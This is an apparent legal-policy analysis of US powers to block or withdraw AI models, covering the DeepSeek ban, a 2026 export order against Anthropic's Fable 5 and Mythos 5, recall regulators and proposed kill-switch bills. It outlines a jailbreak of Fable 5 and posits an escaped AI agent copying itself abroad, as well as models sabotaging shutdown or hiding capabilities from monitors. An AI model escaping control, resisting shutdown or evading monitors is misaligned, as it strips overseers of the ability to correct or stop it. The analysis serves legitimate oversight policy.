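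The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology. Contractors with the relevant contract clauses must check what they have supplied or used and report any DeepSeek product within three business days of finding it, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). The government did not publish the order until 20 October, almost three months after Mullin signed it. Agencies had 60 days from July to request exceptions, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), so that period ended before the public or most contractors knew about the order.

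Broader measures have stalled. In June an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A listing would have restricted what Americans could send to DeepSeek but would not have stopped them from using its models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the government had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over claims that they had copied the abilities of American models.

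Even the limited order led China's commerce ministry to call on the United States to revoke it. The ministry also objected to State Department sanctions on five Chinese entities over the alleged theft of AI trade secrets (The Korea Times, *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*, 2026). In a crisis, a President might need China's help to stop a Chinese model, and a public ban could make that help harder to get.

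### Testing the foreign-model incident

Suppose the foreign developer in the third test incident is Chinese. Blocking would work best if criminals were using the model through the developer's own hosted service. The President or Commerce could forbid American firms to host the service, process its payments or buy access to it. Business customers would leave quickly, but criminals could still reach a server in China through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, and pay in cryptocurrency. American officials could try to persuade the developer to suspend the criminals' accounts, but no American order could force it to.

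If the developer distributed the model through a phone app, Commerce could order Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores. People who already had the app would keep it, but it would stop receiving updates and would eventually fail. An app that sends each question to a remote server would fail much sooner if the server were in the United States and its host had to cut it off. An app that runs a small model on the phone would keep working.

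In the incident as originally described, the criminals have the weights on their machines. Commerce could tell Hugging Face and other American sites to remove the file. Commerce would argue that the developer still has an interest in the file through its copyright, and the developer would invoke the Berman Amendment. Copies would remain on foreign sites and on the machines of everyone who had downloaded the model.

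In principle, Commerce could also ban people from running the model, because the ICTS rules cover the "use" of a technology. Criminals who are already breaking into companies would have little reason to obey, so the ban would mainly affect law-abiding users, including security teams that rely on open-weight models because commercial ones refuse to analyse attacks, as Hugging Face found in July.

Enforcing a ban on use would also require officials to know who had a copy. People can rename weights, modify them or build other models from them. The order Mullin signed addresses this by covering products built on DeepSeek's technology, and agencies can enforce it because they can inspect their own systems and question their contractors. The government has no comparable access to private computers. To stop the criminals in the third incident, it would need to find them and use ordinary search warrants.

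### Reaching an American developer

IEEPA concerns foreign threats and foreign interests, but American developers usually have foreign customers and often foreign investors. Officials might therefore try to use IEEPA in the first test incident, in which an American company refuses to withdraw a model that helps customers attack water systems.

The argument based on foreign customers is more promising. A contract with a customer in another country is property in which a foreign national has an interest, so the President could forbid the developer to serve that customer. If the attackers were foreign, the threat would also have a foreign source. Presidents have already used IEEPA to regulate American companies' dealings with foreign customers. In January 2021 President Trump extended the cyber emergency to cloud companies and directed Commerce to write rules requiring them to verify the identity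 of foreign customers. Commerce proposed such rules in 2024, partly to learn when foreigners were training powerful AI models on American servers.

A ban on foreign customers could cut off Americans too if the developer had no quick way to tell them apart, which is why the June export order took two of Anthropic's models offline for everyone. But a developer that verified its customers could keep selling to Americans. A President who chose a foreign-customer ban mainly to stop domestic sales would also risk a lawsuit, because IEEPA allows its powers to be used only to deal with the foreign threat.

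The existing emergencies would be a poor basis for such an order. In June 2025 Trump narrowed the cyber sanctions order to foreign persons, and the ICTS order concerns technology coming from adversaries. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that IEEPA would have been an "even shakier" basis than export-control law for the June action against Anthropic, partly because of the Berman Amendment and the ICTS order's focus on imports. The President could avoid the import problem by declaring a new emergency, but only Congress could change the Berman Amendment.

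The argument based on foreign investment would reach further, because it could cover the developer's entire business. IEEPA refers to "any interest", and foreign funds own shares in several leading American developers. *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002) is some precedent for applying the law to an American organisation. In that case, a federal appeals court upheld the freezing of an Illinois charity's assets because the charity held them for the benefit of foreigners.

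A commercial developer differs from that charity because foreign shareholders with small stakes neither control its assets nor receive most of the benefit from them. The Treasury's practice supports this distinction, since it automatically treats a company as blocked only when sanctioned people own at least half of it. Almost every large American company has some foreign shareholders, so the investor theory would let a President regulate most of the economy by declaring an emergency. A court would probably reject that theory, even if the government could show that the threat came from abroad.

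## The 2026 export order that took two US models offline

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted an American developer under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rather than IEEPA. The Act lets the department require a licence before sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad, and the President did not have to declare an emergency. The order lasted 18 days, and for the first two weeks no customer could use either of the models it covered.

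### From the letter to the withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes from a copy. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving foreign nationals access to either model anywhere in the world, with criminal and civil penalties for disobeying. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter covered exporting the models from the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing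 them to foreign nationals in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The requirement had no end date.

Americans could still lawfully use both models, but the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore switched them off for everyone within hours.

Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent him questions about his legal authority and his evidence.

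Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and to its own foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed blocked. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

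The government published no conditions when it withdrew the order, but Anthropic had made concessions. It trained a new safety filter to block the technique that had worried officials, though the filter also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt warnings about serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this extended work the company already did with the government. Still, Anthropic made the promises while the government was blocking one of its main products, so it is hard to call them voluntary. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

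### Two accounts of the jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents the government's account as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had shown that a jailbreak of Fable 5 could help make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or pull the model. In his account, the order was a last resort against a company that had put its product ahead of safety.

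Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said the company had received only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws the model found were minor and already known. On 30 June Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But all eight other models that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

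Anthropic ran those tests itself, and Commerce does not appear to have published any of its own. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body, judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extremely strong. But SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute, whose team jailbroke Fable 5 for single questions within hours and, after two more days, sometimes for harmful tasks of several steps. Davies described "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities, but his team had not found one.

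How much any of this matters depends on what the government was trying to prevent. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controls on abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere from controls on any dangerous ability. If the government wanted to control only abilities unavailable elsewhere, Anthropic's comparison with eight other models is a strong answer. If it wanted to control any dangerous ability, the comparison is irrelevant, but nearly every leading model would then need a licence.

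Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this with it. That fear would have fit the regulation Lutnick cited better than a jailbreak did, because the regulation concerns foreign military intelligence.

### Exports, deemed exports and releases

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, cover exports in the ordinary sense of sending or taking an item out of the United States. They also cover "deemed exports". Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residence. For example, letting an Indian engineer on a work visa read controlled chip designs in California is legally an export to India. American citizens and lawful permanent residents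 don't count as foreign persons.

A deemed export therefore requires a "release". Under BIS's *Release*, a release occurs when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange either one orally or in writing. "Technology" means information necessary for purposes such as developing or using an item that the regulations cover.

Commerce can impose a licence requirement by publishing a rule or by sending one company a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce fairly regularly sends these letters to firms that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, naming particular customers, and often follows up with a public rule. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, which Just Security calls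 unprecedented.

### The government's argument

Commerce has not published its reasoning. To justify the order as Anthropic understood it, the government would need four premises:

1. The export regulations cover Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
2. Congress allowed Commerce to control them by letter.
3. The risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence justified a worldwide restriction.
4. A foreign national who uses a model on Anthropic's servers receives an export.

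**Coverage.** The regulations apply to almost any item that is in the United States or originated there, but exclude published software and technology. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests this exclusion might help Anthropic, since so many people used Fable. That argument looks weak to me for a hosted model. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, software is published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, and Anthropic's customers get answers, not the model. To show publication, Anthropic would also have to claim that customers receive the software, which would be hard to combine with its best argument, that there is no export because they don't receive it.

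The exclusion would matter much more for an American developer that posts its model weights online for anyone to download. Commerce would probably have to amend its regulations before it could control those weights, as it did to keep control of computer files for manufacturing guns.

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, which concerns emerging technologies. The text on FindLaw allows "interim controls", such as telling someone that they need a licence, but only for technology that the government has already identified through a separate process. The version on govinfo shows that this process involves several agencies and must include a period for public comment. No public record seems to show that Commerce did this for either model. The bipartisan *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 18 June 2026) asked whether the department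 had skipped the process. A government lawyer could reply that an interim control is useless if it has to wait for comments. That is a fair point about policy, but the statute still covers only technology that has been identified.

Lutnick also cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which requires no such process. It lets BIS demand a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach a military-intelligence user in China, Russia or certain other countries, or serve a military-intelligence purpose there. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines the users as the intelligence and reconnaissance branches of armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. The purposes involve developing, operating or repairing military equipment. Neither definition would cover a criminal who breaks into a water company.

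The government's best reply is that a GRU officer could use Fable through a French account, so only a worldwide rule would keep him out. "Unacceptable risk" is a lenient test, and courts rarely question officials' judgments on espionage. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on nearly any useful American software, while the regulation refers to "specific exports". The letter did not identify which military-intelligence use the models made possible. A licence would not have been easy to get either, because BIS reviews applications under this section with a presumption of denial.

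### Whether using a model is an export

The rest of the argument depends on whether Anthropic exports something when its model answers a question from a user in London or a foreign student in Boston. The weights stay on the company's servers in both cases.

BIS has treated similar services as outside its rules for years. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing. In later opinions, BIS found no export when foreigners used software on an American server, if they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. An ordinary Fable user fits that description closely. The Harvard Law Review essay adds that BIS said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone was not a release, because it reveals nothing.

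The essay also draws an analogy with object code, the version of a program that a computer runs and that people can't easily read. The definition of a deemed export excludes object code, so a company in the United States can give a foreign employee a working program without making a deemed export. It would therefore be odd if letting the employee send questions to a program counted as a deemed export.

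Commerce could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, and the regulations still exclude object code. The Harvard essay finds this decisive. The comparison isn't perfect, because distillation may be much cheaper than reverse engineering. But few users make anywhere near the number of queries distillation takes, so the risk would justify limits on mass querying better than a ban on every foreign customer.

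The order had a stronger legal basis as applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. Anyone who can copy or inspect the weights has access to the technology itself, and Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both describe a control on weights as the natural use of this law. Rozenshtein warns that the order could also lock out, in the short term, some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

He suggests that the government could also reach ordinary users by treating a model's answers as the technology. If Fable tells someone how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer may be "information necessary" to develop it, and sending the answer is plainly a release. This seems to be the government's best theory, but it supports a narrower order. Commerce would have to identify the controlled tools and forbid the answers that help people build them. To ban all access, it would need to show that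 Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which brings the dispute back to the jailbreak. The Harvard essay objects that the letter did none of this and named only the two models, without identifying any outputs.

Rozenshtein calls the government's authority "plausible", while the Harvard essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain". But Rozenshtein also thinks it "far from clear" that remote use is an export, so they disagree less than those words suggest. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and was partly reconstructing what Commerce might argue. The essay could draw on the letter's actual text, so its doubts deserve more weight on whether this order was lawful. The government could still use Rozenshtein's outputs theory to support a better-drafted order.

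Anthropic obeyed without a court ruling on whether ordinary use of its models was an export. The letter required a licence for "exports" but did not establish that ordinary use was one, so the company could in theory have kept serving customers and argued the point later. Few executives would take that risk, because being wrong could mean prison and large fines. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that shutting off access for everyone may also have served a political purpose. Commerce's later letter expressly permitted deemed exports to approved organisations' foreign employees, which suggests that Commerce shared Anthropic's broad reading of "exports".

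### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would resolve much of this by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as it does exports, with licences and penalties. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Its sponsors were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centers.

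ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reported that the Senate had not passed the measure by mid-November. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The bill's history weakens the case for the June order. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS itself lobbied for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. A court wouldn't treat that lobbying as proof of what the existing law means, but Anthropic's lawyers would have cited it.

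Commerce has since acted without the Senate. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the center will give large amounts of computing power to companies from China or certain other countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that this includes using the chips to train or supply models for such companies. The rule regulates the supply of chips, so it doesn't establish that a person in London who types a question into Fable receives an export. The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which had put some model weights on the control list.

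### What an export order can reach

None of the other powers described so far could have taken a model offline as quickly. Commerce took about three years to ban Kaspersky, while Anthropic switched off its models on the evening the letter arrived. Lutnick could act quickly because he didn't have to propose a measure and wait for a response, as other powers require. The order would also have continued indefinitely without further action from him.

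It also left developers of equally capable models unsure whether they needed a licence too. The letter gave no reasons, and Commerce did not answer Reuters' questions about its authority. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier AI that, according to the think tank R Street, ruled out mandatory licensing. Anthropic did not object to the government having a power to block models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called that month for such a power, based on independent assessments and with safeguards against favouritism.

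In the first test incident, where the developer refuses to withdraw its model, an export order would leave the same gap as an IEEPA ban on foreign customers, because a developer that checked citizenship could keep serving Americans, including any attackers among them. R Street points out that an American could also forward the model's answers to anyone. The developer would still have to keep its foreign engineers away from the weights, which could hurt it badly, but a company that served and employed only US persons would be unaffected.

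The escaped agent in the second incident might copy itself to a server abroad. That resembles an export, but a licence requirement works only on someone who can apply for a licence or decide not to send the file. An export order would do nothing against the foreign open-weight model in the third incident, because its developer has already published it abroad.

The threat of an export order may be enough to make developers that do have foreign customers comply. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* says OpenAI released it on those terms on 26 June. OpenAI complied without a public order but said such a process should not become permanent.

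Officials have said that they could use export controls this way again. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) summarises an October interview with Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force. He agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and said that Anthropic had come under them within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. His remarks could make the next order easier to challenge. The test in section 744.22 is whether an item might reach a foreign military's intelligence service, and a developer could quote Michael to argue that the government was instead punishing it for not cooperating.

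## The missing US power to order a domestic developer to withdraw a model

An export order affects a developer only through its foreign customers and staff. If the developer in the first test incident serves and employs only Americans, no law specifically authorizes a federal official to make it withdraw its model, although regulators of food, cars and aircraft have such powers over those products. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) attributes this gap to Congress's failure to agree on a federal framework, which leaves AI to state laws and general-purpose statutes.

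### How regulators stop other dangerous products

For most of its history the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could only ask a company to recall contaminated food. The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 let it order a recall, after first giving the company a chance to act voluntarily. The FDA issued its first such order in April 2018, after a process that took less than a week, against a Las Vegas company that would not recall kratom products containing salmonella.

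The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a carmaker to remedy a safety defect, but it has to investigate and hear the company's side first. Its recalls already cover AI. In December 2023, more than two years after NHTSA opened an investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them an update that added safeguards to its Autopilot driving software.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can move much faster. On 13 March 2019, three days after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed, it grounded the aircraft throughout the United States, and the order lasted twenty months. Flight-control software had pushed the nose down in both crashes.

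The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order a recall after a formal hearing. One such case, about small, powerful magnets, took five years from complaint to order. When the hazard is imminent, the agency can go to court instead.

| Regulator | Standard of danger | Fastest route | The company's chance to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA (food) | Reasonable probability that adulterated food, or food with an undeclared allergen, will cause serious illness or death | Order to stop distribution, once the company has declined to stop by itself | Hearing within two days of the order |
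| NHTSA | Defect that creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or breach of a vehicle standard | Recall order after an investigation | Before the order, and afterwards in court |
| FAA | Emergency affecting air safety that requires immediate action | Immediate order without notice | Afterwards, in a federal appeals court |
| CPSC | Imminent and unreasonable risk of death or severe injury | Lawsuit in a federal district court | Before the judge rules |

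No US regulator can order a domestic developer to withdraw a general-purpose AI model. The Commerce Department's testing center can evaluate a model but can't restrict it. No federal statute provides for a withdrawal order, defines how dangerous a model must be before the government may stop its sale, or tells a company how to contest an order. As a result, the export order Anthropic received in June gave no reasons and no end date.

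These agencies can act against AI inside a product they already regulate, and they can do so more easily when the product requires a licence. In October 2023 a driverless taxi operated by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits with immediate effect, citing an unreasonable risk to the public. It could do so because Cruise needed a permit to operate, whereas a developer needs no permit to offer a chatbot or a coding agent.

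### Asking a court to stop the developer

The Justice Department can ask a federal judge for an injunction, and the judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours. In April 2011 the department used this route against Coreflood, a network of about two million infected computers that criminals were using to steal banking passwords. The judge let the government replace the criminals' control servers with its own, which sent the malicious program a command to stop running. This is the closest precedent for a court-ordered shutdown of an AI agent, and the same approach would work well against the escaped agent in the second incident if the agent depended on servers that investigators could find.

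A developer that refuses to withdraw its model is harder to reach because the government must show that the developer itself is breaking a law. In the Coreflood case, the Justice Department relied on statutes that allow injunctions against fraud and illegal interception. Here the developer's customers, not the developer, are attacking water systems, and in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) the Supreme Court held that a company doesn't aid terrorists merely by offering them the same service as everyone else. Officials could argue that the ruling doesn't apply if they had shown the developer particular accounts and it had kept serving them. But that would support an order to close those accounts, not to withdraw the model.

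The government might also sue without a statute authorizing it. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court upheld an injunction against the leaders of a railway strike, partly because the strike's obstruction of interstate commerce resembled a public nuisance. Judges have since grown wary of such suits. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that Congress had considered giving the executive such a power and declined. A developer's lawyers would make a similar argument by citing the shutdown bills now waiting in committee.

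For water systems, an older law comes close to providing this power. Section 1431 of the Safe Drinking Water Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) act when a threatened attack on drinking water may seriously endanger people's health and state and local authorities have not dealt with it. Congress added the words about attacks in 2002. The EPA can go to court or issue orders "as may be necessary" to protect the people who use the water. In January 2016 it used the section to order Michigan and Flint to deal with the lead in Flint's supply.

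The wording doesn't limit these orders to utilities and polluters, so the EPA could try issuing one to the developer. The developer would object that Congress did not give the EPA control of AI in a law about drinking water, and the major questions doctrine would make that a serious objection. An order to block requests about waterworks' control systems would have a better chance than an order to withdraw the model. The section would not help if the customers were attacking banks instead.

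A search warrant worked well against the escaped agent but would be of little use here. Copying the weights would leave the service running, and a judge would be unlikely to let investigators seize all of a working company's servers because some customers had committed crimes. Prosecutors could try to forfeit the model as property used for hacking. An owner can defeat civil forfeiture by showing that it did all it reasonably could once it learned of the crime. A developer that had ignored official warnings might struggle to show this, but the case would still take months.

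### The Federal Trade Commission and informal requests

The FTC can ask a court for a preliminary injunction against an unfair business practice. It must show that the practice is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. A household's loss of water fits the first two conditions fairly well. For the third, the court would have to weigh the harm against all of the model's benefits.

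The FTC has already made companies delete AI models. In 2021 a photo app called Everalbum had to destroy the face-recognition algorithms it had built from users' pictures. But that was a settlement over how the company had obtained its data. The FTC is also less willing now to treat it as unfair to supply a tool that could be misused. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, a writing assistant that could produce fake reviews, but in December 2025 it set aside the resulting order.

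Officials can also ask a developer to act voluntarily, as the White House did in June when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Most food and car recalls begin the same way, but a food company knows the FDA can order a recall if it refuses, whereas an AI developer has to guess what will follow. OpenAI received its request in the same month that the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline, so it had a recent example of what might happen if it refused. In the test incident, the developer has already refused. Officials could threaten its federal contracts, but in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Supreme Court confirmed that they may not use threats against a company to suppress speech, and a developer would probably claim that a model's answers are speech.

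### A governor's emergency powers

California's governor has broader emergency powers than any federal official discussed so far. Under the state's Emergency Services Act, he can proclaim an emergency when conditions such as fire, epidemic or "cyberterrorism" put people in extreme peril on a scale no single county can handle. He can then issue orders with the force of law, exercise all the state's police power in the affected area, and commandeer private property, for which the state must pay. A state appeals court interpreted these powers broadly in a 2021 pandemic case.

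A governor could argue that California's existing emergency statute lets him order a San Francisco developer to switch off a model that is helping people attack the state's waterworks. No governor seems to have tried this. The maximum penalty for disobeying is a $1,000 fine and six months in jail, so he would need a court injunction to make a large company comply. The company would argue that an order affecting customers in all fifty states interferes with interstate commerce. Governor Newsom's administration has asked for a new statute, which suggests it has limited confidence in the existing one.

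The Cato Institute's objections to broad state powers are fairly strong here. California's governor alone decides whether the facts justify proclaiming an emergency, and emergencies have no automatic expiry date, although the legislature can end one by resolution. The first governor to use the power might also have political reasons. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and shutting down a famous chatbot would bring a candidate a lot of attention. The early legislative vote that Cato proposes could shorten such an order but would not prevent it.

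States can also sue. CalMatters reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the week of 16 November 2026 to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. A state judge who found the company liable could order it to change its practices, though such an order would probably take a long time to obtain.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has the job of reviewing the government's existing authorities over AI. The review could save days in a crisis if the Force used it to decide which agency would act and had lawyers draft the papers in advance. It might find provisions like the EPA's power over water. Emil Michael, one of the Force's vice chairs, already favours export controls.

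A review cannot add a power that Congress hasn't granted. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts also interpret ambiguous statutes themselves rather than defer to the agency that enforces them. A court could therefore reject a new reading of an old law during a crisis, after officials had built their plans on it.

### Three proposals for a shutdown power

Two bills in Congress and one set of recommendations in California would create this power directly. Under all three, the company would switch off its own model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* stresses this point about the first bill because the bill's name suggests that the government would operate the switch itself.

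| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | State officials |
| Who must obey | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a hosted model that took over $100 million of computing to develop | Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun to | Companies that refuse to contain a dangerous system |
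| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred | A present or impending risk of catastrophe | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk of losing human control |
| When the order ends | No date set | After 45 days if provisional, 90 if final; final orders are renewable | When the imminent danger has passed |
| Court review | Federal appeals court, on a petition within 60 days | Only final orders, except for constitutional claims | At once, with the order in force meanwhile |

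### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require large developers to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order any of those steps in proportion to the danger. Large developers would also have to report incidents within 15 days.

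A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records and warn its users. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary hadn't answered after five days, the request would fail automatically. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, and breaking the Act's other rules $2 million a day.

The trigger is a "covered incident", which can be any of four things:

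- A model sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.

The refusing developer would mostly escape the AI Kill Switch Act. Even if everyone knew its model was dangerous, officials would have no firm power over it until serious harm had happened. The model doesn't resist shutdown, hide anything or pursue goals other than those its customers set. Officials could perhaps call the attacks conduct "unintended by a developer", but only once ten people had died or the damage had reached $100 million. Before that, the Secretary could identify dangerous accounts, and the developer would have to be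 able to suspend them, but the bill doesn't clearly require it to suspend them.

The escaped agent easily meets the definition of an incident, but the order would have no useful recipient. The developer can't reach the copy, and the firm leasing the servers almost certainly doesn't earn $500 million a year by offering the model to others.

Broadband Breakfast reported that Representative Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends in early January. He joins the House Democratic leadership that month, so the idea will probably remain under discussion even if the bill fails.

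### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a broader 2026 House bill on transparency and outside audits, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on the same day as Lieu's bill. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also provide help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

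The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, and could skip the usual notice and chance to fix the problem if there were no time. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. To keep the restriction in force, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The Secretary would also have to state from the outset the conditions for ending the restriction, and lift it once they were met. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to ten years in prison.

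This fits the refusing developer much better, because the Secretary could act before anyone was hurt. The argument would be about whether attacks on waterworks could plausibly cause harm on that scale, and whether the model's help was available elsewhere. The second question was central to the June dispute, when Anthropic showed that eight other models could write the same code as Fable 5. The bill excludes information that people can find in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could no longer win under that exclusion by pointing to its competitors' chatbots. It might still argue that help from a rival's model counts as "publicly available".

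Section 8 would also protect developers from improvised orders. Any federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only under section 8, and a developer could sue to block any other attempt. But the protection would depend on the reason officials give. Lutnick's June letter relied on the risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, and a later Secretary could cite that ground again to avoid section 8.

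The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, independent verification and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Shutdown orders aren't on that list, so California's proposed power might survive but lose much of the reporting and auditing around it. Broadband Breakfast reports that under a revised summary of 19 November, the bill would keep stricter state laws, but no new text had followed a week later.

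### California's proposal

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including its "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He asked a panel of four experts for advice, and his office released the result on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists independent testing at every stage of a model's life, shutdown protocols verified by outsiders, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

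According to UA.News, the safeguards would require officials to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and would let a developer ask a court for a temporary injunction. After each order, the state's emergency services office would investigate what had happened. Officials would need compelling evidence, a stricter standard than the preliminary determination that would be enough under the FRONTIER Act, and a court could intervene sooner than under that act.

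This proposal was made for cases where a developer refuses to act. Officials would still need compelling evidence, and in the test incident the developer disputes the evidence. The federal government has better access than the state to intelligence about foreign hackers, and the state might have trouble proving its case without classified material.

Nothing has become law yet. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

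### The Hugging Face intrusion under each proposal

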